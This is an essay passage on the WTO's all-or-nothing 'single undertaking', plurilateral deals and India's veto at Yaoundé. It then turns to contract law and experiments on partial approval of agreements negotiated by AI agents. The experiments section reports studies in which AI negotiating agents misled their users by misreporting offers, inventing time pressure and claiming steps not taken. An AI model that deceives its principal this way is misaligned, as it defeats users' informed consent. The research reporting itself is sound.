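American legislators had to accept or reject the Tokyo results as a whole, but other governments could choose among them. *Single Undertaking* (Patel, 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, lists six codes, on subsidies, anti-dumping, customs valuation, import licences, product standards and government purchasing. Three other agreements covered aircraft, dairy products and beef. Some countries, mainly rich ones, joined all the codes, others joined one or two, and many joined none.

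Patel gives reasons for staying out that have little to do with evading duties. The large traders had often written the codes among themselves and then presented the finished texts to the rest. The subsidies code added procedures for investigating subsidies but hardly limited the subsidies themselves, least of all in farming. The round also did nothing about rich countries' quotas on textiles from poorer ones.

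The American complaint was about free riders, countries that enjoy the benefits of an agreement without accepting its duties. Under the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to one country must give it to all members. Suppose a code gives each country a benefit of 5 from the others' compliance, and complying is a burden of 2. A country that signs gains 3, while one that stays out gains 5 because the signatories can't treat it worse than they treat one another, so if every government reasons this way, nobody signs.

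In 1980 the United States and India disputed whether India was entitled to the benefits of the subsidies code. The code allowed a country to charge extra duties on subsidised imports only if it first showed that they injured its own industry. American law required this test only for imports from countries that had accepted the code's obligations. India signed the code without promising to limit its export subsidies, and the United States refused to apply the code between them. India complained that this broke the most-favoured-nation rule. The two countries settled in 1981, after India made a limited commitment on subsidies.

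Free riding on tariffs was probably a smaller problem than American officials claimed. Patel cites a study finding that, in the two rounds before Tokyo, up to 90 per cent of the American imports that benefited from tariff cuts came from countries that had made cuts in return. Negotiators did this by choosing the products carefully. A rule on how to investigate dumping is harder to target, because officials would normally apply it to imports from everywhere.

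### Everything or nothing in 1994

Ministers launched the Uruguay Round in 1986 with a declaration that called the round's launch, conduct and results "parts of a single undertaking". The Tokyo declaration had also called its negotiations "one undertaking", and that round had still ended in optional codes. At first, few governments took the 1986 phrase to mean that every country would have to accept every result. India's ambassador said in 1987 that the talks on goods and on services were politically one project but legally separate, which on Patel's account implied no duty to accept each outcome.

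Accounts differ on who wanted the stronger version. Patel traces the idea to the European Community, which did not want to make concessions on farming until it saw what it would get elsewhere. Wolfe reports another view, that American officials turned to it around 1990 to prevent a second set of optional codes. They had to submit everything to Congress as one package, and may have wanted other governments to face a similar constraint.

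Both accounts are compatible with the idea that countries linked the subjects because they could gain more by trading concessions across subjects than within one. Farm exporters such as Argentina wanted access to European markets but had little to offer Europe within agriculture. American and European companies wanted protection for patents and services abroad, and poorer countries wanted an end to the textile quotas. Weaker countries could use the linkage too. At a meeting in Brussels in 1990, Latin American farm exporters refused to accept the other results without progress on agriculture.

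In December 1991 the head of the GATT, Arthur Dunkel, issued a complete draft. It required every member to accept every subject, and negotiators could change it only by consensus. A country that disliked a clause would normally have withheld its agreement, but now it had to persuade everyone else to remove the clause. Over the next two years the United States and the European Community still rewrote the parts on farming they disliked, because nobody could easily stop them. Patel concludes that poorer members became little more than spectators.

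The final agreement opened the WTO treaty for acceptance "as a whole". The treaty makes the agreements in its first three annexes binding on all members and allows almost no reservations. Four small agreements, on aircraft, government purchasing, dairy products and beef, went into a separate Annex 4 and bind only the countries that sign them.

A country could in theory have stayed out of the WTO and kept its rights under the old GATT. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) describes how the United States and the European Community closed off this option by joining the WTO and withdrawing from the 1947 treaty. Suppose a country's existing rights are worth 10 to it. The new package keeps them, adds textile exports worth 3 and requires patent laws that reduce the total by 5, leaving 8. If the country could keep its 10, it would refuse. But once the largest markets have left the old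 treaty, refusing would leave it with something close to 0, so it signs.

All 128 governments that belonged to the GATT at the end of 1994 had joined the WTO by 1997. This is weak evidence that they all thought they had gained, because it shows only that each expected to do better inside the WTO than outside it.

Defenders of the package can cite Wolfe, who says that poorer countries accepted rules on patents and investment in exchange for new limits on rich countries in textiles and tropical products. But rich countries kept most of their textile quotas until the last day of a ten-year phase-out, while poorer countries had to set up patent offices, customs systems and food inspection. Economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that carrying out three of the agreements could cost a poor country 150 million dollars, more than a year's development budget in many of the poorest.

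The single treaty made it easier to enforce bargains that linked different subjects. If a member wins a dispute and the loser does not comply, the winner may withdraw concessions under a different agreement from the one the loser broke. In 2000, after the Community had failed to correct its banana import rules, the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend some of its obligations on copyright and other intellectual property towards Community members. Ecuador bought too little from Europe to hurt it with tariffs, but it could now threaten intellectual property protection, which Europe had bargained hard for. Ecuador never carried out the threat, but it later got a settlement. This would have been much harder under the Tokyo system, where each code had its own dispute procedure.

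### How far the rule was to blame for Doha

The declaration that launched the Doha Round in 2001 went further than its predecessor by making the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of the results a single undertaking. Ministers hoped to finish by January 2005, but the talks broke down in July 2008, mainly over agriculture. India and the United States could not agree on how much food imports should have to surge before a poorer country could raise its tariffs. In 2015 ministers recorded that they no longer agreed on whether to keep negotiating under the Doha declaration.

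Critics of the rule reasonably object that a single undertaking makes finished work wait for unfinished work. The number of subjects also strains small delegations, which can't attend all the meetings. And a government that hopes to gain in another subject will hold back its concessions until it sees that gain. In the Doha round, richer and poorer members disagreed about whether progress on services depended on progress on agriculture or the reverse.

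Wolfe concludes that the WTO could not have managed without the rule. Separate talks on agriculture and on services began in 2000, before the round, and made no progress. In his view, the few separate agreements that governments reached in the 1990s, on telecommunications, financial services and computer equipment, may even have made Doha harder, because companies that had already got what they wanted no longer pressed their governments to finish the larger deal.

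Events after 2015 support him on farming. Members stopped treating the round as a single undertaking and negotiated subjects separately, but they still have not agreed on farm tariffs or on most farm subsidies. On 23 November 2026 WTO officials briefed members on the history of the import safeguard that had divided India and the United States in 2008. The WTO's report on the briefing, *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026), still describes the negotiations as "stalled". If the single undertaking had been the main obstacle to a farm agreement, dropping it should have helped by now.

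WTO members did conclude an agreement on customs procedures in 2013 by taking it out of the Doha package. The all-or-nothing rule therefore seems to have delayed agreements that were ready, but it does not explain the failure on the hardest subject.

The WTO's practice of deciding by consensus may explain more of the trouble. In July 2014, after ministers had agreed on the customs text, India blocked the formal step needed to bring it into force until it got a firmer assurance about its public food stocks. No rule connected the two subjects, but India could link them because the decision needed its consent. It dropped its objection in November, when the United States agreed to the assurance.

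### Choices inside the package

WTO members have accepted the same agreements but not the same obligations, mainly because each member negotiates a national schedule of commitments and attaches it to the treaty. All members agree not to raise tariffs above the ceilings in their schedules. India's ceilings average about 50 per cent and those of the United States about 3 per cent. For services, each member lists the sectors it will open to foreign companies and the conditions it attaches, and remains free to restrict access to most of the others.

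A schedule lets a country exclude things, as a reservation does, but the other members see the exclusion before they sign and can demand something in return. At the kitchen table, Dev could not tell which clauses had been won through concessions. Negotiating exclusions before signing solves that problem for the ratifier only if someone keeps a record of the bargaining. The GATT deals with this in its rules on later changes. A member that wants to raise a tariff above its ceiling has to negotiate with the countries most affected, usually by offering cuts on other products. If they can't agree, it may raise the tariff anyway, and those countries may withdraw concessions of roughly equal value.

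Suppose a country raises its tariff ceiling on cheese, which costs its main supplier 4 million dollars a year in lost sales. The country can offer that supplier lower tariffs on wine worth the same amount, or expect it to raise tariffs on one of the country's exports. Compensation depends only on the value of the loss, which people can estimate from trade figures years later, so it doesn't matter what the supplier originally gave in return for the cheese tariff. This works less well for a patent law or a safety rule, because customs records don't show its value.

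The Trade Facilitation Agreement, the customs agreement of 2013, lets poorer members choose when their duties begin. Each developing country sorts the agreement's measures into three categories:

- Category A contains what it will do as soon as the agreement applies to it, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B contains what it will do after a transition period that it sets.
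- Category C contains what it will do after a transition period and once it has received help, such as training or equipment.

A country can choose when to apply each measure, but it can't leave any out. Category C also ties a duty to the help the country needs to carry it out. A country that had no part in drafting the agreement can sort the measures sensibly, because it needs to know only its own customs service. To strike out a term safely, it would have to know what the term was worth to the other countries.

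Members can also end up with different duties because some are slow to ratify. Once two thirds of members have accepted a change to a WTO agreement that affects members' rights, it generally takes effect only for those that have accepted it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023), by the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn, notes that Côte d'Ivoire was under the amended version of the WTO's intellectual property agreement while neighbouring Ghana was under the original. The amendment makes it easier to export cheap copies of medicines to countries that can't make their own. The difference had little practical effect, because an earlier waiver gave much the same permission to members that had not ratified, but Ungphakorn warns that the rulebook could become messy as more changes arrive.

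### A treaty with an expiry date

The 2022 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas, and for fishing depleted stocks, unless the subsidies help restore those stocks. Members could not agree on the wider subsidies that lead to too many boats and overfishing, so they left them for later talks.

Governments that cared most about the wider subsidies feared that the others would accept the first half and lose interest in the rest. Article 12 therefore ends the agreement automatically if members have not adopted comprehensive rules within four years of its entry into force, unless the WTO's General Council, in which all members sit, decides otherwise. The agreement entered into force on 15 September 2025, so the deadline is September 2029.

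This is a single undertaking with a delay. Members get the benefits of the first half while they negotiate the second, and lose them if they fail. Governments that value the first half therefore have a reason to agree to the second, but a government that dislikes both has a reason to refuse, because refusing can end the first half too. The General Council normally acts by consensus, so the same government could also block an extension.

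At a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, members renewed their commitment to finishing the talks. *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, reports that even this was uncertain beforehand. Indonesia insisted on registering its concerns about how the 2022 agreement fits with the Law of the Sea Convention, and the conference circulated its statement as an official document. Like a declaration under that Convention, the statement recorded Indonesia's position without excluding any of the agreement's terms.

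### One refusal at Yaoundé

Because agreements among all members are so hard to reach, groups of members have begun to negotiate among themselves, much as in the Tokyo Round. The resulting "plurilateral" agreements bind only the countries that join. To become part of the WTO's system, such an agreement must be added to Annex 4 of the WTO treaty. Article X:9, as quoted by the Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, lets ministers add one "exclusively by consensus".

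The largest of these is the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement. *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, a guest article for SMN News by two of its supporters, Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, describes the agreement as modest. It asks governments to publish their rules on foreign investment, simplify their procedures and cooperate with investors. It does not require them to admit particular companies, and it gives investors no right to sue governments.

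Supporters of the Investment Facilitation Agreement have asked the other WTO members twelve times to add it to Annex 4, and at least one member has refused each time, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) records. IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* names India, Turkey and South Africa as the regular objectors. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Turkey did so at the opening of the Yaoundé conference. On 28 March India was the only member to refuse. According to the Third World Network, Cameroon and the African members had pleaded with India not to.

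Reports of the agreement's support vary because they count different groups on different dates:

| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | February 2026 | Participants in the agreement |
| 129 | March 2026 | Participants, 92 of them developing countries |
| 131 | June to October 2026 | Participants, 94 of them developing countries; 79 per cent of WTO members |
| 165 | 28 March 2026 | Members that supported adding the agreement to Annex 4 |

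The first two figures come from the IISD and from *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*, a notice by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). The figure of 165 comes from Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter for Canadian farmers, and includes about 36 members that had not joined the agreement but were content for others to have it. Some press reports in September still gave the outdated figure of 129 participants.

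India has blocked the investment agreement, even though the agreement doesn't bind it, because it argues that investment is not a trade subject and that WTO members never agreed to negotiate on it. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that adding the agreement would erode the WTO's "functional limits", according to Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026). India's argument has some force, because members dropped investment from the Doha Round in 2004 after a long dispute. But the agreement is narrower than the rules they rejected then.

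A second reason is leverage. If willing groups can conclude the agreements they want, they have less need to win India's consent with concessions on the subjects India cares about, such as its food stocks. Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026), a commentary by an Australian think tank, suggests that India is blocking the deal to gain an advantage in other disputes. A trade expert quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *India was against plurilateral deals. Is that stance shifting after BRICS summit?* (2026) says voluntary groups could not replace what India would lose, because rich countries would not join a group on cutting their own farm subsidies, and such an agreement would be useless without them.

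For a country that wants others to make a difficult change, this is the best argument for a single undertaking. Optional agreements favour subjects on which every signatory expects to gain from that subject alone. But India has had its veto throughout the years that the farm talks have stalled, and it still has no permanent settlement on food stocks. Blocking an investment agreement harms the 131 members that want it, and it is not clear that India has gained anything by doing so. Like Lord Harrowby in 1804, India may be more worried about the next such request than about this one.

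Countries also linked subjects at Yaoundé without a formal rule. Members had agreed on a programme for reforming the WTO, but would adopt it only with a deal on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books. The United States wanted a permanent ban on these duties, which several poorer countries opposed. Some of them tied the length of the ban to a separate moratorium on certain patent complaints. Ministers could not agree on the ban, so they adopted neither it nor the patent moratorium, and the reform programme went back to Geneva for more talks.

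### Going ahead without consensus

The blocked groups are going ahead without waiting for India. On 29 March the participants in the investment agreement announced that they would start to bring it into force while still seeking a place in Annex 4. At the same conference, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves. By July there were 67, or 40 per cent of the membership, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In September a trade journalist reported 72 signatories, but it is unclear whether more countries had joined or he was counting a wider group.

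Any group of states may conclude its own treaty. The dispute is over which WTO services this group may use. Its members want the organisation's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to keep the treaty's records, and its staff to support the agreement, including in disputes. In July, India asked what institutional basis the arrangements had when members had reached no consensus. Pakistan said it had no objection to the substance but had not been consulted. The United States and Brazil, which usually support agreements among some members, also questioned its status, and the United States said flatly that it was not a WTO agreement. Okonjo-Iweala replied that WTO rules did not prevent her from accepting the role, but urged the group to resolve the issue with the other members.

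The answer has practical consequences for non-participants because the WTO's staff and budget are limited, and work on an agreement among 67 members leaves less time for the others. Another question, dating from the Tokyo Round, is whether participants have to extend the benefits to everyone. Batra (2026), in *Brics and beyond*, a column in an Indian newspaper, identifies this question and the legal place of such agreements in the WTO as the two issues that will decide their future.

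India put forward its own principles on 16 September 2026, shortly after a BRICS summit in New Delhi. The group, which includes India and China, had called there for "appropriate pathways" into the WTO for agreements of this kind. In its paper, quoted in the Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026), India wants members to accept that staying out of an agreement is legitimate and "should not prejudice the rights or interests" of those who do so. It also wants special treatment for poorer countries to be central to any new rules, and safeguards against diverting money and staff from work that all members have agreed on.

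These concerns are reasonable. They address the harm that a partial agreement can do to people outside it, which the Vienna rules on reservations hardly consider. But the paper sets out principles for safeguards without proposing any. Batra considers it mostly a restatement of India's earlier position. Ungphakorn, in Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), reports that experts disagree on whether India is softening its position or wants to look more conciliatory.

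More countries also share India's concerns than the vote at Yaoundé suggested. In October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group, which has 64 WTO members, circulated a paper on reform. The group wrote that agreements among some members must stay within the WTO's mandate, and that nobody should present them as a substitute for the normal procedures when consensus fails. Forty of the group's countries participate in the investment agreement. They may want this agreement and still fear the ones that richer countries will propose next. WTO members would have to adopt any safeguards by consensus, which Ungphakorn notes could take even longer if the safeguards are part of a larger reform package.

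## AI agents that negotiate for people: contract law and experiments

Governments can use rules written for joining only part of a treaty, but a person whose AI agent has negotiated a lease or supply contract has to rely on contract law, which leaves much less room for partial acceptance.

### Crossing out a clause in a contract

Traditionally, an acceptance has to match the offer on every term, which lawyers call the mirror-image rule. Someone who agrees to most of an offer but changes the rest has made a counter-offer, which ends the original offer. In the English case *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), a seller offered a farm for £1,000 and the buyer replied with £950. The seller refused, and the buyer then tried to accept at £1,000. The court held that there was no longer an offer to accept.

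Suppose the agents of the furniture maker and the shop cannot bind their owners and can only hand over a finished draft. The shop's owner signs it and sends it to the maker's owner as her offer. If he crosses out the returns clause, she owes him nothing unless she agrees to the shorter version. She doesn't have to reply, because silence normally does not count as acceptance in contract law, whereas a government that stays silent for twelve months about a treaty reservation has accepted it. He has given up a deal worth 7 to him in the hope of one worth 11, and she is free to sign with someone else.

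A party can ask about changing an offer's terms without rejecting the offer. In *Stevenson v McLean* (1880), a buyer of iron asked whether the seller would allow delivery over two months, got no answer, and accepted the original terms. The court treated his message as an enquiry and upheld the contract. An AI agent could likewise keep an offer open while asking whether the other side would sign without a clause, if it worded the message carefully.

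American sales law relaxes the mirror-image rule because companies often trade using printed forms that don't match. Section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, makes a definite acceptance binding even if it adds or changes terms, unless the acceptance is expressly conditional on the other side agreeing to those terms. Between merchants, minor additions become part of the contract if the other side does not object in time. When two forms contradict each other, most courts drop both clauses and apply the Code's default rule.

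This approach can reward someone who strikes out a term. Suppose the shop replies "Agreed, but we will pay on delivery". If a court treated this as an acceptance, it would drop both payment clauses and apply the Code's default, which is payment on receipt of the goods. The shop would get what it asked for, and the maker would end up at −1 in a deal he would have refused. Courts generally prevent this by holding that a reply is not an acceptance if it departs significantly from a term the parties bargained over. That test is manageable when people bargain over price and quantity and leave the rest to small print, but it will be harder to apply if AI agents haggle over every clause.

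The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which covers sales between businesses in different countries, makes a smaller exception. Under Article 19, a reply that accepts an offer with immaterial changes counts as an acceptance unless the person who made the offer objects without undue delay. But the article treats any change to price, payment, quality, quantity, delivery, liability or the settlement of disputes as material, which leaves little besides packaging and paperwork. A buyer who strikes out an arbitration clause has therefore made a counter-offer, whereas in treaty law the International Court of Justice upheld the United Arab Emirates' reservation to the Genocide Convention's clause giving the court jurisdiction over disputes.

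These rules apply while the deal is still open. If a user has authorised an agent to conclude the contract, the contract exists once the agents agree, and a user who then crosses out a clause is only requesting a change. If a human agent exceeds his authority, the person he acts for may still adopt the deal, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires her to adopt all of it. Otherwise she could keep the other side's concessions and disown her own. A computer program is not legally an agent, so a court would have to apply this rule by analogy, but the reason for it applies equally to AI agents.

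Consumer law sometimes keeps only part of a contract in force. Under a 1993 European directive, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, but the rest of the contract still binds both parties if it can work without that term. The directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A consumer whose AI agent haggled over a clause might lose this protection for that clause, though it is unclear whether courts would count bargaining by software as individual negotiation.

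### Agreements made by software

Contract law has traditionally looked for a "meeting of the minds". *Artificial Incompetence?*, a student note in the Southern California Law Review, argues that this idea does not readily apply when AI makes the whole agreement. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has tried to remove that doubt with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can copy into their own legislation. The Commission adopted it in July 2024 to cover uses that include AI and transactions between machines (UN Information Service, 2024).

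Article 5 of the Model Law prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity solely because no human reviewed what the software did. Article 7 attributes the software's actions to the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The user may still have other defences, such as fraud, because Article 7 leaves the rest of the law in place. Article 7 also gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed on, so two businesses could presumably agree that nothing their agents settle binds them until a person approves it. Neither article covers a user who wants to keep some terms and refuse others.

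Businesses need not wait for legislation, because they can write such rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer clauses for this, in a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. By default, each business is bound by what its system does. The draft then gives four options for an "unexpected outcome", such as an action outside the limits the user set:

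| Option | Is the user bound by an unexpected outcome? |
|---|---|
| A | No |
| B | Yes, unless the user objects promptly and the other side agrees to release it |
| C | No, if it gives prompt notice, but it may choose to be bound |
| D | Yes, unless it gives prompt notice that it does not want to be bound |

These options require an unexpected outcome, so they would not help an owner who merely regrets a clause that his agent had authority to accept. Option C also lets the user look at a surprising deal and keep it only if it turns out well. Under option D, a user who does not act in time is bound by the whole deal.

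The draft refers throughout to "actions" of the system, and its definition covers using the system in connection with forming a contract. It does not specify whether accepting a single clause is an action. Suppose the shop told its agent to pay no more than half in advance, and the agent agreed to pay everything. If the action is the whole contract, the shop can escape the contract, and both sides lose the deal. If the action is only the clause, the shop can disown the payment term and keep the terms on exclusive sales and returns. Businesses that use the draft's terms would benefit from specifying which they mean.

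### Users who must consent to the deal

Law can determine who is bound, but it takes experiments to find out whether people use an approval step well. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. In half of them, one side had a user, simulated by another AI model. The agent could ask this user for instructions at the start and during the bargaining, and needed the user's consent to close the deal. The user could only accept or refuse the whole deal, and the bargaining continued after a refusal.

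On average, the side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more than the same side without one. The gain varied greatly between games:

| Game | What the agents settle | Change in payoff with a user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8 |
| Ultimatum | The split of $100 | +25.9 |
| Service Contract | An hourly rate and the contract's length | +19.2 |
| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4 |
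| Car Sale | The price of a car | +1.4 |
| CaSiNo | Shares of food, water and firewood | +1.0 |
| Deal or No Deal | Shares of books, hats and balls | −0.7 |

The last two results are not statistically different from zero. They come from the games in which the two sides value several items differently and can both gain by trading, as the maker and the shop did. In the other five games, only one number affects the payoffs, and the two payoffs add up to a fixed sum whenever the agents make a deal. This is true even in Service Contract, where the length of the contract affects neither side's score. The user's gain in these five games must therefore have come mostly at the other side's expense. Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user conceded in smaller steps and, in some games, opened with more aggressive offers. These tactics help in a dispute over one price but don't help either side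 find a good trade.

This result is discouraging for someone asked to judge separate terms, because a contract with many terms resembles the two games in which the user made no measurable difference. But these users never had the option to approve only part of an agreement, so the result isn't evidence that partial approval would fail.

The researchers also varied how much the user took part:

| The user's part | Change in payoff (%) | Negotiations in which the agent misled its user (%) |
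|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7 | 14.3 |
| Briefs the agent, then leaves it to decide | +7.0 | 8.8 |
| Only ever leaves it to the agent | −0.3 | 8.6 |

About half of the gain came from the opening conversation, in which the agent learned what its user wanted. A user who gave no information gained nothing, and the agent still misled that user in roughly one in twelve negotiations.

Most of the misleading behaviour was misreporting, which includes leaving out an important alternative. Agents also claimed to have taken steps they had not, or invented time pressure. In one game, an agent urged its user to accept, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. A ratifier who wants to strike out a clause depends on this kind of information, because only the agent knows how the other side reacted when the clause came up. Agents also presented their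 users' wishes as firmer than they were. One user described a price as a strong target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

The rates ranged from 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better model might remove much of the problem. Another AI model identified the misleading statements. Its labels agreed well with a human's, but the researchers checked this on only 20 negotiations.

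In a smaller test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed only the user's final consent step. Agents then misled their users in 4.3 per cent of negotiations, down from 13.4 per cent, and the users' payoffs hardly changed. The researchers think that agents do much of their misreporting when they present a deal for approval. If so, clause-by-clause approval could increase misreporting, since each request would give the agent another opportunity for it. Letting users read the agents' messages did not reduce the rate of misreporting (13.9 per cent), although the researchers did not measure whether those users were harder to fool.

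These simulated users knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them and could tell the agent at the start, so they had little left to correct in the final check. A real person reading a long contract may notice only at the end that a clause matters, so these results don't justify giving up people's consent.

### More than three issues

*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested real people, but as negotiators rather than ratifiers. The 32 participants played tenants negotiating a rental with an AI landlord, OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, in varying order. Every issue had seven options, and participants could see what each option was worth to them but not to the landlord.

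If the rent included all utilities, for example, the tenant got 110 points and the landlord 20. If it included slightly fewer, the tenant got 100 and the landlord 35. So the tenant could give up 10 points to give the landlord 15 more, and could ask for something in return on another issue. Finding such trades requires some idea of how many points the landlord gets for each option.

Participants' payoffs, as a share of the maximum possible, held steady as the number of issues rose from one to three. They then fell by about one standard deviation from three issues to five and again from five to seven, which are large effects for this kind of study. Participants also became less confident in their results. An analysis of more than 300 papers, cited in the study, found a similar threshold at three issues when people bargain with one another.

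The participants then repeated the four negotiations with a visual aid that used the landlord's offers to estimate which options the landlord would accept, and coloured these green. With the aid, payoffs no longer fell significantly as issues were added, and at seven issues the agreements were 12.4 points closer to the best available ones. But everyone negotiated without the aid first, so some of the improvement may be practice. The experiment used this order because people who had seen the aid could not forget what it taught them. The order does not affect the finding that payoffs fell beyond three issues, which comes from the unaided round.

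A ratifier's task is easier than the participants' because she does not have to make offers. But if she sees only the finished text, she cannot learn about the other side from its replies, as the participants could with the landlord. The study's issues were also simpler than real clauses, since each had a known value that did not depend on the others. If people lose track of five independent issues with their own scores in front of them, they are unlikely to judge forty connected clauses well without help. The aid suggests that an estimate of what each term is worth to the other side might help.

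### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Zhu and colleagues let people edit an AI's proposals, which is closer to partial approval than anything the other two experiments allowed. In their three-player game, people traded coloured chips, and each player had different private values for the colours. Each participant played one game with an adviser that proposed a move, one with a coach that commented on the player's own move, and one with a delegate that could move without the player's approval. Participants could also ignore the AI on any turn.

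When asked which they would choose again, 44 per cent of participants picked the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted none. Groups without AI achieved 54 per cent of the maximum possible gain, and groups with access to the delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more. That result is weaker than it looks, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten after the researchers corrected for making three such comparisons, and because the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played the same kind of game and tended to propose trades that looked fair.

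Zhu and colleagues blame human editing for the adviser's poorer results, but editing seems to have done little harm. Players sent 71 per cent of the adviser's proposals unchanged, and when they edited one, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Accepted trades that began with the adviser, including edited ones, produced nearly as much joint gain as the delegate's trades (3.20 against 3.29). Trades that players in the adviser games proposed without help produced only 2.68, so most of the difference seems to have come from players who did not use the AI's proposals.

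Each proposal here was a single swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and players had a minute to make it, including about ten seconds waiting for the AI. The study therefore shows little about how people would edit a long contract with more time, but it suggests that most users would leave most of an agreement alone, and that those who changed it would tend to be cautious.

The coach's results are more worrying for partial approval. Players who had already decided whether to accept an offer kept to their decision 96 per cent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. An AI may therefore need to warn a ratifier that a clause is linked to another before she marks it for deletion.

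### An experiment on partial approval

In none of these three studies could people keep some terms of a finished deal and refuse the rest. A direct test would need pairs of people with real money at stake, each with an AI agent, bargaining over perhaps eight terms. The researchers would set the payoffs so that some terms are linked and others are separable. They would then assign each pair at random to one of four procedures:

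1. The agents know that each person will cast an up-or-down vote on the whole deal.
2. The agents know that one person may strike out terms, after which the other may accept or refuse what remains.
3. The agents expect an up-or-down vote, but one person may strike out terms anyway.
4. The agents know that either person may send a term back for another round.

Comparing the second procedure with the third would separate the two kinds of harm partial approval can do. In the furniture bargain, the two sides lose 2 in total if the returns clause is struck out unexpectedly, and 4.5 if the shop's agent expects it. An experiment that surprised the agents with the strike-out would not measure the larger loss.

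Half of the pairs could also see a record of which terms the agents had traded for one another. If people with the record rarely struck out linked terms, ignorance of the links would be the main problem, and better records could fix much of it. If they went on striking out linked terms, they would probably be trying to keep a concession without giving what their agent had traded for it. The researchers would also need to ask people how much control they felt they had, since a procedure with slightly worse deals might still be worth having. The study would have to be large, because Zhu and colleagues could not firmly establish a gain of 8 points with 81 groups.

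Researchers could first run the experiment with simulated users, as Pan and colleagues did, which would cost little and show how agents respond to each rule. But simulated users have perfect access to their payoffs, so the results would understate how often real people strike out the wrong terms.

### Does cheap renegotiation solve the problem?

Someone who favours partial approval could reply that refusing a clause matters much less when AI agents do the bargaining, because two agents might settle on a replacement in minutes. By comparison, states took four years to rewrite the seabed part of the Law of the Sea Convention.

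This argument works best when the agent has misunderstood its user. Suppose the returns clause costs the maker 8, not the 4 his agent assumed, and is still worth 6 to the shop. The maker could offer the shop 7 a year to give up returns, and each side would gain 1. A new round is worthwhile if it costs the two owners less than 2 in total. Such misunderstandings are probably common when an agent has learned its user's wishes from a short conversation.

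If the agent was right that the maker would pay at most 4 to remove the returns clause, another round of negotiation could only move money from one side to the other, because the shop would want at least 6 to give up returns. The maker would still like to strike out the clause if it could do so without paying. Easy renegotiation is therefore a good reason to let people send a clause back, since the other side can then ask for a price that shows whether the change is worth making. It is a much weaker reason to let them delete the clause on their own.

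Fast agents also don't spare people the burdens of reopening a deal. If the shop gives up returns, it will want something in exchange, so the maker's owner has to read the new draft and judge it as a whole. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's evidence suggests he may struggle once more than three issues are in play. The other side may find a better partner in the meantime, and since a counter-offer ends the original offer, he may not be able to go back to it. Once the shop has paid in advance or the maker has cut the wood, reopening the deal is expensive.

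Extra rounds are not always productive either. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, but the gains came in zero-sum games. The longer a negotiation lasted, the more likely agents were to give the other side false information or promise things outside the deal, and this increase was steeper for agents with a user.

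Finally, easy renegotiation helps only those who ask for it. *Artificial Incompetence?* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT advised various fictitious clients on a standard commercial lease. When advising individuals, it tended to recommend renegotiation less often and suggest smaller changes than when advising companies and non-profit organisations. The experiment used an earlier model and a single type of contract. If the pattern persists, individuals would benefit less from easy renegotiation than companies, which are more likely to have a lawyer to point out a bad clause.

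## Ways to let people approve parts of an AI-negotiated agreement

Sending a clause back to the agents keeps both sides involved, but it means another round of negotiation and another draft to read. Other procedures settle the matter in one step, and the furniture bargain can be used to compare them. In thousands of pounds a year, the maker gains 8 from payment in advance and 5 from the shared van, and loses 2 on exclusive sales and 4 on returns. The shop loses 3 on payment in advance, and gains 1 from the van, 7 from exclusive sales and 6 from returns. The whole agreement is therefore worth 7 to the maker and 11 to the shop.

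Suppose the maker's owner now has to approve the text, and the shop's owner can refuse any version he sends back. In one case, the maker's agent valued everything correctly. In the other, it misjudged the returns clause, which actually costs the maker 7, perhaps because it didn't know that he rents storage by the week. The agreement is then worth only 4 to him but still 11 to the shop.

| Procedure | Agent was right (maker + shop = total) | Agent misread returns |
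|---|---|---|
| Up-or-down vote | 7 + 11 = 18 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
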